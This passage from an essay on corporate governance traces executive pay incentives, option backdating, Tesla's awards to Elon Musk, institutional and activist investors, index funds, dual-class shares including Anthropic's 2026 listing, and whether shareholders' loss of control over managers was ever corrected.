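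The figure of $3.25 may understate how strong incentives were. Ma and Shleifer imagine a company worth $1 billion whose chief executive owns 5% of the shares, worth $50 million, and has no other wealth. A worthless $100 million investment would cost him $5 million, a tenth of his wealth, and few people would give up that much for the prestige of running a slightly bigger company. A study they cite found that the average chief executive in Sweden had 45% of his wealth in his company's shares.

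The better measure depends on the kind of drift. For a perk such as a $10 million jet, the relevant figure is the $3.25 per $1,000, and Jensen and Murphy were right that it gave a manager little reason to refrain. For a strategy that could raise or lower the value of the whole company by a fifth, even a small fraction can be a large sum. At $3.25 per $1,000, a manager who loses 20% of the value of a $5 billion company loses $3.25 million himself.

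### The options boom

Boards responded mainly with stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the board grants a manager options on a million shares at $50, he gains $20 million if the price rises to $70 and loses nothing if it falls to $30. An option therefore costs the company less than a share and gives a stronger incentive per dollar, but it also rewards gambling, since the shareholders alone bear the losses.

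Hall and Liebman (1997), in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, studied the largest American companies from 1980 to 1994. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at salary and bonus, which rose by only about 1% when a company's value rose by 10%. Hall and Liebman added the changes in the value of the chief executive's shares and options. By this measure, a 10% rise in a company's value went with a 12% rise in pay in 1980 and a 39% rise in 1994, according to NBER's *CEO Pay is Linked to Firm Performance Via Stock Options* (1998). Average pay, counting new options but not gains on old ones, rose by 209% over the same period. These results show that "paid like bureaucrats" was no longer a fair description by 1994, but they do not contradict Jensen and Murphy's results, because a manager can own a trivial fraction of a company and still stand to gain or lose millions.

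In 1993 Congress tried to restrain executive pay by stopping public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year of each top executive's pay from their taxable profits. It exempted pay that depended on performance, which included most options. Options had already been spreading for years, though many people have blamed the options boom on this exemption. Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, found that companies replaced some salary with performance pay, though not much, and that total pay did not fall. Congress abolished the exemption in 2017, long after companies had become used to paying in shares.

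Accounting rules probably mattered more. Until the mid-2000s, a company that granted options at the market price did not have to count them as an expense. *The Trouble with Stock Options* (Hall and Murphy, 2003) argued that boards therefore treated options as nearly free and gave too many to too many people, most of them below the top executives. An option costs shareholders what an outside investor would pay for it, but it is usually worth less to a manager who cannot sell it and already has too much of his wealth in the company.

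Institutional Investor reports that average executive pay at the largest companies, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.8 million a year in the 1980s to $4.1 million in the 1990s and $9.2 million by the early 2000s. Companies mostly added incentive pay on top of salaries, although Jensen and Murphy had wanted it to replace them.

Jensen himself became worried about the results of incentive pay. After the internet bubble, he argued that managers of overvalued companies had used dubious accounting and made bad acquisitions to keep their share prices up. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck later examined how managers adjust reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem with teachers paid for test scores, but a chief executive who improves his own score can destroy billions of dollars.

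### Did managers capture the remedy?

Bebchuk and another law professor, Jesse Fried, made the strongest case against executive pay in their book *Pay without Performance* (2004). They argued that managers largely set their own terms, whereas economists had assumed that boards bargain with managers on the shareholders' behalf. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive, or simply have to work with him, gain little by haggling over money that isn't theirs. This applies even to directors who count as independent. On this view, executive pay is partly a result of the agency problem, even though it also helps to reduce it.

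In their account, managers limit how much they take because investors and the press would be outraged by too much. Managers therefore prefer forms of pay that attract little attention or look like a reward for success, such as generous pensions, severance deals and options that pay out whenever the stock market rises. The theory predicts that more powerful managers will receive higher pay that is less closely tied to performance, and that companies will disguise that pay.

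Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the first prediction in 2001 by looking for pay that rewarded luck. An oil company's profits, for example, rise with the world price of oil, which its chief executive does not control. They found that pay rose about as much with lucky gains as with other gains, but companies with a large shareholder on the board rewarded luck less. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that Bertrand and Mullainathan attributed this pattern to poor governance at companies with scattered shareholders.

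Some pay for luck is sensible. Holmström warns against removing the oil price entirely from oil executives' pay, since they should consider it when they decide where to drill. A manager who is paid only for beating rivals may also lose interest in how the industry is doing. These reasons might explain why many boards reward luck, but they don't easily explain why having a large shareholder leads boards to reward it less. One later study found that boards rewarded good luck more than they punished bad luck, which would fit Bebchuk and Fried's argument very well. A more recent study found no such difference.

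Backdating is better evidence of disguised pay. Suppose a company's shares cost $40 on 1 March and $60 on 1 April. The board grants an option on 1 April but dates it 1 March, so the manager can buy at $40 and already has a gain of $20 a share. In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor, reported that share prices tended to fall just before option grants and rise just after them. Even the part of the movement due to the overall stock market followed this pattern, which no executive could have predicted, so Lie suggested that companies were choosing the dates afterwards.

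Lie and Randall Heron later estimated that 29% of companies had manipulated grants to top executives at some point between 1996 and 2005. The practice became much less common after August 2002, when executives had to start reporting grants within two days. William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, settled a case over backdated options for $468 million in 2007. A board may openly grant an option that is already worth $20 a share, but companies that backdated hid this gain from their shareholders and avoided an accounting expense. Many of them also backdated ordinary employees' options, so the accounting motive must explain some of the backdating.

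### Talent and company size

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered a rival explanation in 2008, in which boards bargain perfectly well. Companies compete for a limited number of talented managers, and a slightly better manager is worth more to a bigger company. In their model the largest companies hire the best managers, and pay follows roughly this rule:

pay = constant × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of own company)^(1/3)

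If one company grows eightfold, its chief executive's pay doubles, but if all companies grow eightfold, all chief executives' pay rises eightfold, because every company can afford to bid more for the same people. Between 1980 and 2003, the market value of large American companies rose about sixfold, and so did their chief executives' pay.

The model requires only small differences in talent. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, which is still $16 million for a company worth $100 billion. The model therefore explains how a competitive market could produce enormous pay, but not why boards would reward luck or backdate options.

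Size and pay rose together after 1980, so both accounts fit those years, and other periods are more useful for comparing them. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that pay barely grew from the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s, when large companies were growing considerably. This counts against size as a general explanation, although companies in those decades mostly promoted their own people and so had less need to outbid one another. The managerial power account has more trouble explaining the years after 2000. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* reports that average pay in 2010, valued when boards granted it and adjusted for inflation, was about the same as in 1998 and lower than in 2000, which is odd if managers had simply been taking what they could.

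A better test is to compare companies of the same size whose boards differ in strength. If competition for talent determines pay, a private equity firm that owns the whole company should have to pay managers as much as a weak board does, whereas if managers' power determines it, pay should fall when such an owner takes over. This is difficult to test because the comparison requires similar managers doing similar jobs, and new owners often change both. For now, it seems most likely that competition explains much of the general level of pay, while managers' influence affects its terms.

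Those terms have changed since the options boom. Once companies had to count options as an expense, many switched to shares that a manager receives only after staying for several years or meeting set targets. Harvard Business Review (2021) put median pay for chief executives in the Americas at $16.7 million, of which 9% was salary, 16% annual bonus and 75% long-term incentives. A survey by the data company Equilar for the Associated Press found a median of $17.1 million in 2024 at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote, told Fortune (2023) that the share of S&P 500 companies paying their chief executive an outsized amount relative to other top executives fell from more than half in 2013 to about 20% ten years later.

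### Elon Musk's awards at Tesla

In January 2018 the board of the carmaker Tesla granted Elon Musk options on about 12% of its shares, in twelve equal parts. For Musk to earn each part, Tesla had to reach a higher market value, from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion, and meet a target for revenue or profit. Tesla was then worth about $59 billion. Shareholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast, excluding those of Musk and his brother. Musk had earned every option by January 2023.

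Tesla's plan for Musk looks like what Jensen and Murphy had asked for. If Tesla reached $650 billion, its value would have risen by about $590 billion and Musk would gain $56 billion, or roughly $95 for every $1,000. But he already controlled 21.9% of the votes, and the shares behind them earned him about $219 for every $1,000. It is hard to know whether he would have worked less for Tesla without the options. He also ran SpaceX, so the award might have drawn more of his attention to Tesla, but it did not require him to spend a set amount of time there. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have suggested limiting his outside work.

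A shareholder sued, and in January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the options. It found that Musk had controlled the process despite lacking a majority of the votes. The directors had shown no sign of bargaining with him over the size of the award, had not compared it with other companies' plans, and had told shareholders too little about their ties to him. When Tesla's lawyers objected that no company was comparable, the court replied that such an extraordinary award made a comparison more important.

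Tesla then held a second vote, sending shareholders a copy of the ruling, and the holders of most of the disinterested shares again backed the award. The court refused to change its decision. The second vote is only modest evidence that the original terms were fair, because a shareholder who thought the 2018 award far too generous could sensibly have voted to keep it. By then Musk had already done the work, and Tesla had warned that a replacement plan might bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion.

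In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the options, which were by then worth more than $100 billion according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. The justices reasoned in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) that nobody could give Musk back six years of work, and that gains on shares he already owned were not payment for that work. They had "varying views" on whether he and the directors had breached their duties, and did not decide the question. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that they also did not decide whether the second vote had cured any breach. The shareholder who sued won one dollar in damages for Tesla.

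Tesla had meanwhile moved to Texas, and in November 2025 its shareholders approved a much larger award for Musk that could reach $1 trillion, as NBR's *Tesla shareholders say yes to Elon Musk’s $1.8tr pay package* (2025) reported (its headline is in New Zealand dollars). The award consists of about 423.7 million shares, again in twelve parts, and the highest target is a market value of $8.5 trillion. Musk had earned none of the shares by May 2026, according to IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat and $158 billion pay* (2026). Tesla valued the award at $132.3 billion when granting it. The figure of about $158 billion in many headlines includes an interim award that was later voided, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026).

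Both accounts of executive pay fit this case. Tesla's shareholders became very rich under Musk, and its directors plainly believed that no one could replace him. Yet these directors had worked with him for years, and his threat to give more attention to his other companies was credible because nobody had limited his right to run them. The award was meant to bring his interests closer to the shareholders', but if he earns the new shares, the votes that come with them will also make him harder to remove.

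On 3 December 2026 Tesla's shareholders approved its 2025 executive pay in a non-binding vote and re-elected Musk to the board for three years, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). Small investors own an unusually large part of Tesla, and many of them never vote. In September the SEC had cleared a programme that automatically votes participating small investors' shares with the board (Lambert, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, 2026). Managers in Means's day, by contrast, had to send out a new proxy form every year.

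## Institutional investors, activists and founders

Small investors matter much less at most other large American companies, where institutional investors now hold most of the shares. In 1950 institutions held about 6% of American shares, and households owned nearly all the rest. Cheffins reports that the households' portion fell to barely half by the early 1990s, 46% in 2000 and 36% in 2008. According to *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (Gilson and Gordon, 2013), institutions owned more than 70% of the stock of the thousand largest companies by 2011. The biggest asset managers have kept growing, and BlackRock alone managed more than $13 trillion for clients in late 2025.

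Gilson and Gordon trace the shift to two causes. American governments left much of retirement saving to private pensions and required employers to fund them in advance. Finance theory also persuaded savers to spread their money across many companies, which a fund can do cheaply. More Americans than ever therefore own some stock, though usually not much. Eldar and Van Loo (2023), in *Unequal Ownership*, report that the share of stock owned by the bottom 90% of households has fallen from about 22% to 11% since 2000.

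Unlike a small shareholder, an institution can own enough shares to make a campaign against the board worthwhile, which in the earlier example took more than 5%. The proportion of public companies with an institution holding at least 10% of the shares rose from 12% in 1980 to 30% in 2008. Cheffins also cites 2016 figures for the 20 largest companies without a controlling shareholder. On average, the five largest institutions held 21% of the shares and the fifty largest held 44%, so a few dozen people could in principle agree to replace the board.

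Observers have long expected institutional investors to restrain managers. In 1959 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called the growth of institutional holdings the only looming threat to managers' autonomy. Berle noted the same year that institutions which disliked a company's managers simply sold its shares. In the early 1990s institutional pressure helped to remove several well-known chief executives, and Forbes magazine suggested that Berle and Means's account was out of date. But a 1998 survey found that even the most active institutions spent less than 0.005% of their assets on governance, which is less than $5,000 for every $100 million.

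### Roe's political explanation

Mark Roe, a law professor, proposed that ownership of large American companies was scattered partly because of politics. Voters distrusted concentrated financial power, and politicians stopped banks and insurers whenever they seemed about to build up large stakes in industry. Most scholars had thought scattered ownership inevitable, because large companies needed more capital than any family had and more expertise than most heirs had. This was hard to believe by 1990, since German and Japanese companies with large shareholders were competing very successfully with American ones.

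Cheffins summarises the laws Roe had in mind. Commercial banks could not own or deal in shares, and rules discouraged insurers from buying any. Other rules penalised mutual funds and pension funds that put large sums into a few companies. For instance, a mutual fund that calls itself diversified has to invest three-quarters of its assets in holdings of no more than 10% of any company's votes.

Britain is a useful test of Roe's theory because its institutions faced fewer legal barriers. In the mid-1990s the 25 largest institutions typically held a majority of a British company's shares between them. British law also gives shareholders' meetings more control over major decisions than Delaware law does, as Burkart and colleagues point out. Yet in 1994 Bernard Black and John Coffee found that even large British institutions were reluctant to intervene. Activism also remained rare in the United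 States after 1992, when the SEC made it easier for institutions to discuss a company with one another. Roe's theory may well explain why no American bank or insurer became the dominant owner of a large company, but it does not explain why institutions that already have large stakes make so little use of them.

### Reluctant to start, willing to follow

Gilson and Gordon argue that fund managers are agents too. A saver's money passes through a fund manager before it reaches a company's managers, and each may have interests that differ from the saver's. Most fund managers earn a percentage of the assets they look after, and they attract assets by doing better than their rivals.

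Suppose two rival funds each own 5% of a company worth $10 billion, and the first spends $2 million on a campaign that raises the company's value by 1%. Each fund's holding gains $5 million, but the first fund's savers gain only $3 million after paying for the campaign, so its manager looks slightly worse in the rankings. Selling the shares of badly run companies is cheaper and makes the manager look better.

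Gilson and Gordon describe small shareholders as "rationally apathetic" but institutions as "rationally reticent". Institutions rarely propose anything, but they have the staff to judge other people's proposals and enough votes to decide the outcome.

Activist hedge funds supply the proposals. Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and rich individuals. Coffee and Palia (2015) note that the activist ones are undiversified and typically hold significant stakes in a few companies. An activist might buy 6% of a $10 billion company for $600 million and press it to sell a division or replace the chief executive. If this raises the company's value by 7%, the fund gains $42 million. Nickolay Gantchev estimated in 2013 that a campaign ending in a proxy contest costs nearly $11 million on average, which would leave about $31 million. Hedge fund managers commonly keep a fifth of the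 profit, here more than $6 million.

In 1929 Rockefeller needed 14.5% of the votes, a famous name and a fortune to remove one chairman. Engine No. 1, a new fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 with 0.02% of the shares, because the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each backed some of its candidates. Its stake was worth only about $40 million, so the rise in Exxon's shares could hardly have been its whole reward. The publicity was probably also valuable to a firm looking for clients.

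This is a persuasive account of how a small stake can move a large company, but few disputes reach a vote. According to *The Agency Costs of Activism*, activists rarely hold 10% or more of a company and settle most disputes privately with its managers. Coffee thinks managers settle largely because the chief executive's job is in danger. The activist sometimes gets benefits that other shareholders do not, and the big index fund managers have complained that such deals exclude them. These fund managers still have some influence, since a chief executive who expected their support would have less reason to settle, but nobody consults them on the terms.

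### What activists do to company value

Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas (2008) studied about a thousand campaigns by American hedge funds between 2001 and 2006. The target's share price rose by about 7% more than the market around the time the activist disclosed its stake, and the gain did not reverse over the following year. The funds achieved at least some of their aims in two-thirds of cases. Afterwards, chief executives of the target companies left more often, and the companies paid more cash to shareholders, which Jensen had favoured.

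Critics replied that activists raise the share price in the short term by cutting things a company will need later. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015) tested this by following about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 for five years each. They found that profitability and Tobin's Q improved after the activists arrived, with no sign of the later collapse in share prices that the critics had predicted.

Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charlie McClure (2019) accepted much of this data but disputed the usual interpretation. Earlier researchers had mostly given every company equal weight. If a $20 million company gains 50% after an activist arrives and a $10 billion company loses 1%, the average gain is 24.5%, but shareholders have lost $90 million in total. DeHaan and colleagues found that the long-term gains came from the smallest fifth of targets, which were worth $22 million on average. When they weighted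 companies by value, the long-term effect was indistinguishable from zero.

They also questioned whether activists caused the improvement in profits. Activists tend to pick companies after an unusually bad spell, and such companies often recover anyway. The targets' profits improved no more than those of similar companies that had suffered the same slump without attracting an activist.

There is therefore little evidence that activists ruin companies, and not much more that they greatly improve large ones. The 7% rise is still good evidence that investors expected some benefit. Part of the rise may have come from investors hoping that the company would be sold. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in 2009 that the gains were concentrated in targets that another company later bought, which would make activism partly a cheaper way to start a takeover.

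### Why index funds do so little

An index fund buys the shares in a market index, such as the S&P 500, and holds them for as long as they stay in it. If a company's managers are bad, the fund can't sell the shares, so it can only try to improve or replace the managers. But the fund's own manager earns very little by doing so.

Suppose an index fund owns 7% of a company worth $10 billion, and better oversight would raise the company's value by 1%. The fund's holding would grow by $7 million. If the manager charges a fee of 0.05% a year, its income would rise by $3,500 a year, enough to pay for a few hours of a good lawyer's time. The fund's savers would gain even if the oversight cost them $1 million, but the manager would have to pay for it with its own money. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much, so the improvement would not attract new clients.

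Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019) concluded that index fund managers spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too much to the people who run them. They counted about 45 people overseeing companies at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street, although each firm held shares in thousands of companies. They estimated that this work cost less than 0.2% of the firms' fee income. The three firms did not nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. Bebchuk and Hirst suggested that index fund managers also defer to companies because companies choose who runs their employees' pension plans, and because using their votes aggressively might provoke politicians into restricting them.

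Edward Rock and Marcel Kahan, among others, have defended index funds. Many governance questions come up at hundreds of companies, so a manager can study each question once and apply the answer everywhere. If a manager holds $3 trillion of American shares and a better voting policy raises their value by 0.1%, the shares gain $3 billion and the manager's fees rise by $1.5 million a year, enough to employ several specialists. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon added that index funds compete with other kinds of fund for savers' money, so their managers have a reason to care how the whole market performs.

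These calculations suggest that index funds will oppose staggered boards at every company but will not investigate whether a particular chief executive is competent. The evidence is roughly consistent with this. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim (2016) compared companies near the cutoff between the Russell 1000, an index of the thousand largest companies, and the Russell 2000, which covers the next two thousand. Companies just below the cutoff are about the same size as those just above it, but they are among the largest in their own index, so index funds hold more of their shares. The companies with more index fund ownership had more independent directors and fewer takeover defences. On contested questions, however, Davidson Heath and colleagues (2022) found that index funds sided with managers more often than other funds did.

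In *The Problem of Twelve* (2018), the Harvard law professor John Coates warned of the opposite danger, that about a dozen people at the largest fund managers might soon have practical power over most American public companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about 5% of the average S&P 500 company in 1998 and more than 20% in 2017. Since many small shareholders don't vote, the three firms cast about a quarter of the votes, and Bebchuk and Hirst projected that their share could reach 40% within two decades.

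Both worries can be justified. An investor who controls a quarter of the votes and usually supports management gives managers a large advantage from the start of any contest, but can still decide the outcome by changing sides. The remedies conflict, though, because if the index funds followed Bebchuk and Hirst's advice to do more, they would use more of the power that troubles Coates.

### New limits on large holders and their advisers

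American regulators have recently sided with those who think institutions have too much influence. Activists used to have ten days to disclose a stake above 5%, and could keep buying at the pre-disclosure price until then. Gilson and Gordon opposed shortening this period because the gains on those purchases help pay for a campaign, but in 2023 the SEC cut it to five business days.

Institutions that do not seek to influence control can file a much shorter form. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that an institution might lose the right to use it if it pressured managers, for example by hinting that it would vote against the directors unless they gave up a staggered board. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they considered what they could still say. Because filing the long form for every holding above 5% would be very expensive for them, the guidance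 discourages the kind of general policy that the index funds' defenders regard as the funds' main contribution.

Proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, have faced more direct attacks. They recommend how institutions should vote, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has called investors who rely on such advice lazy. By one count, companies put 250,000 questions a year to a shareholder vote, and Cheffins reports that fund managers seldom depart from the advice they buy. Control may thus shift again, from the fund manager who votes on savers' behalf to the adviser.

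In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring proxy advisers to warn clients when a recommendation was not based solely on shareholders' financial interests, though a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing it against the two main firms. A federal appeals court held in July that the SEC could not regulate voting advice under its rules on soliciting proxies. In December President Trump ordered the SEC to review its other rules on advisers. Glass Lewis had already said it would stop issuing one standard set of recommendations from 2027, and in January 2026 JPMorgan's fund managers replaced outside advisers in the United States with their own AI system.

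Fund managers have begun to pass votes back to their clients. BlackRock started with large institutions in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street have since offered a choice to some small investors. Clients usually pick a standing policy, such as voting with the company's board or following an adviser's environmental guidelines, rather than vote on each question. About 40,000 people picked a policy in Vanguard's 2024 trial, a tiny number for a firm with more than 50 million clients, and about 30% of them chose to always vote with the board.

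Passing votes back to savers reduces the power that Coates fears. But a saver with $10,000 in an index fund may have only $5 in a given company, and so has even less reason to study it than the small shareholders of 1929 had. If the savers who take part choose to follow the board, managers' positions become more secure. Eldar and Van Loo suggest technology that would collect shareholders' preferences and then either vote on their behalf or pass the preferences to fund managers, who would have a duty to consider them. This might spare savers the effort of studying each company, if their preferences can be turned into sensible votes on questions they have never heard of.

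### Shares without effective votes

Institutions have votes that they could use, but the founders of many technology companies have made sure that nobody else's votes can change the outcome. They usually do this with two classes of shares, one for the public with one vote per share and one for themselves with ten. A founder then needs only a little over 9% of the shares to have a majority of the votes, because 9.1% multiplied by ten is slightly more than the other 90.9%.

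In 1925 the bank Dillon, Read sold non-voting shares in the carmaker Dodge Brothers to the public and kept control of a company worth more than $100 million with an investment of about $2 million. After a public outcry, the New York Stock Exchange refused to list most such shares for about sixty years, then began allowing them in the 1980s because of competition from other exchanges. Control through unequal votes was still uncommon among established companies in 2016, when Cheffins counted 78 cases in an index of 1,500. It is much more common among new ones. According to figures collected by the finance professor Jay Ritter and cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

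The rocket company SpaceX went public in 2026 at a value of $1.77 trillion. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Musk has a claim to about 42% of the company's profits and more than 80% of the votes.

Shareholders have not obviously suffered from unequal votes. Ritter found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Some of the difference may arise because founders with control can plan without fear of dismissal. But the founders of the most promising companies are also in the best position to demand control, so the figures are weak evidence of how unequal votes affect an ordinary company. Three years is also too short to show how a founder will behave after twenty.

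Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, went further when it filed to go public in October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
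| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share. The Class F share also elects the directors whom the trust does not choose, so the public's votes decide nothing if the founders agree. According to the filing, Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Lichtenberg mentions an exception in which the Class F share follows the split in the public's votes if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote.

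Founders' shares ordinarily lose their power as the founder sells them or gives them away. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, which together seem to come to roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% between them, but the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however little they own. Their control ends only when the company that holds the Class F share has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then become staggered.

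Anthropic's stated reason for these arrangements is that it should not always do what shareholders want. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust is supposed to keep the directors to that purpose, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described how the trust's power would grow from electing one of five directors to electing three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors, much like the boards that Means compared to the Catholic Church. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees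 together overrule the trust, which would make it weaker than its power over the board suggests.

Buyers did not mind much. The public offering in November raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, and business partners bought another $26 billion of Class N shares (Anthropic, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

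These buyers never had control. A Class A holder is a disempowered principal from the first day, and a Class N holder lacks even formal votes. Neither can hope for a hostile bid or a proxy contest, because no bidder or activist could win against the founders. They can still sell their shares and sue disloyal directors. Delaware also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance the competing interests, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares.

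Most small shareholders in the companies Berle and Means described had never had control. Those who gave it up were mainly founders, their heirs and other large shareholders, and they were paid for their shares. Cheffins quotes a 1943 newspaper report of wealthy families selling their holdings piecemeal to many small investors. These buyers acquired votes that were already too scattered to use. Shareholders as a group lost control over several decades, but few individual shareholders had it taken from them.

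Anthropic's buyers could see the terms and refuse them, but a saver in an index fund does not make that choice. In 2017 the company that runs the S&P 500 stopped adding businesses whose shares carry unequal votes, partly because large institutions had objected, but it dropped the ban in 2023. When such a business joins an index, the funds that track the index have to buy its shares at whatever price other investors have set.

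## Does the episode show that agency drift gets corrected?

Many people read the history of the American public company as a case of agency drift, a growing gap between what agents do and what their principals want, that eventually came right. Bratton (2023), in *Shareholder Primacy versus Shareholder Accountability*, calls managers' accountability to shareholders corporate law's great unsolved problem for the best part of a century, and reports that scholars now think shareholders have solved it or at least brought it well under control. Anyone who infers from this that other agents will also return to their principals' interests is relying on five claims:

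1. Shareholders lost control of large companies to managers.
2. The loss of control cost them money.
3. Correctives such as takeovers and incentive pay arose because of that cost.
4. The correctives reduced the drift.
5. Similar correctives would arise in similar cases.

Only the last claim is a forecast, but it can be no stronger than the history behind it.

### Better results and restored power

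Correcting agency drift can mean that the principal gets better results from the agent, or that the principal regains the power to direct the agent. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a trustee invests a family's money badly for years, then improves because a new tax rule rewards careful investment. The family is richer but still cannot remove him. If a court instead let the family replace him, they would have that power, but they would end up poorer if they chose someone worse.

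Bratton divides "shareholder primacy" in the same way, into a norm about purpose (managers should run the company for the shareholders' financial benefit) and a norm about power (shareholders should be able to tell managers how to run it). The two norms went together until about 2017, when BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street began backing environmental and social proposals that managers opposed. These votes showed that shareholders could overrule company managers, but fund managers cast them, and it was unclear whether the savers whose money was invested would gain anything.

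### Whether owners lost control, and what it cost

Diamond, in *The 'Corporate Governance' Myth*, denies that owners ever lost control. He argues that a fairly coherent class of large investors, directors and share-owning executives has run big companies all along. He complains that Berle never explained why a rational capitalist who owned and controlled a business would give up that position. When Andrew Carnegie sold his steel company to the group J. P. Morgan had organised, ownership and control passed together to the new owners.

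The objection is fair for 1901, but Means classed the resulting company, U.S. Steel, as management-controlled by 1929. Owners had ordinary reasons to sell to scattered buyers. Cheffins quotes a 1955 newspaper article that listed the Depression, high taxes on incomes and estates, and growing companies' need for new capital. He also cites a study that found that by 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1% of the voting stock. Diamond has a stronger case for recent decades, in which founders have kept extra votes and boards have paid executives in shares. But boards adopted share-based pay partly to bring managers back into line with shareholders, so it is poor evidence that managers had never strayed.

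The cost of the loss of control is much less certain. Comparisons of profits under owner and manager control mostly found no difference, and Ma and Shleifer observe that investors have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return. The American economy did extraordinarily well in the decades when managers were most secure. The conglomerates and the oil companies' spending in the 1970s are good evidence of waste, but nobody has a reliable figure for the total.

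This uncertainty makes it harder to draw lessons from how long correction took. If managers were costing shareholders only a little, a slow response is unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about how quickly principals would respond to a grave loss. If the losses were large, the delay is a serious problem for the view that drift corrects itself.

### Why the correctives arose

*The End of History for Corporate Law*, by the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, is the most confident account of shareholders' success. They wrote in 2001 that no serious competitor remained to the view that company law should aim to increase long-term shareholder value. They thought companies would best serve society as a whole if managers answered to shareholders while contracts and regulation protected everyone else. They did not mean that shareholders matter more than other people.

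Their explanation supports the claim that drift led to its own correction. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, many Americans hoped that professional managers would act as disinterested experts in the public interest. The failure of the conglomerates largely ended that hope. Support also fell for the German practice of giving workers seats on the board and the French and Japanese practice of having officials steer companies. Companies that answered to shareholders could raise capital more cheaply and abandoned bad investments sooner. Meanwhile, pension and mutual funds gave millions of people a stake in share prices and organisations to press their interests as shareholders.

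The timing fits less well, because half a century separates Berle and Means's diagnosis from the takeover wave of the 1980s. Counting from 1932 exaggerates the delay somewhat, since the separation of ownership and control became the norm only after the Second World War. Berle himself wrote in 1959 that shareholders usually still had working control of large companies in 1929. But even counting from the early 1950s, shareholders waited about thirty years before raiders began to frighten managers.

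Many of the correctives also owed much to other causes. Looser antitrust policy and junk bonds aided takeovers, corporate scandals aided the push for independent directors, and lenient accounting rules encouraged the use of stock options. Estate taxes had helped to scatter shares, and the tax deduction for interest later helped buyout firms to gather them up again. Shareholders' losses gave bidders and reformers a reason to act, but they do not explain why the means to act arrived when they did, and some of those means might easily have arrived later or not at all.

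Hansmann and Kraakman (2011), in *Reflections on the End of History for Corporate Law*, accept much of this. International capital markets were open before 1914, and the public company spread through every major economy. War and depression then closed those markets, and companies no longer had to compete as hard for investors' money. In their view, this isolation allowed German workers, French and Japanese officials and American managers to gain control. Shareholders recovered influence when the markets reopened, and another depression or a confrontation between great powers could reverse the process. If this is right, the correction depended on open capital markets, which shareholders did not create and could not keep open.

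Competition is also a less dependable corrective than it sounds. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that a company that insists on a good return may have to leave a market because a wasteful rival accepts a poor one. They expected shareholder-controlled companies to win mainly in new and fast-changing industries.

### Better results for shareholders

Shareholders certainly became richer. Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, examined why the value of American corporate shares, per person and after inflation, rose by 7.2% a year between 1989 and 2017. At that rate, values grow about sevenfold in 28 years. They divided the increase as follows:

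| Cause | Part of the increase, 1989–2017 |
|---|---|
| A larger share of companies' output going to shareholders | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Investors demanding less reward for risk | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% |
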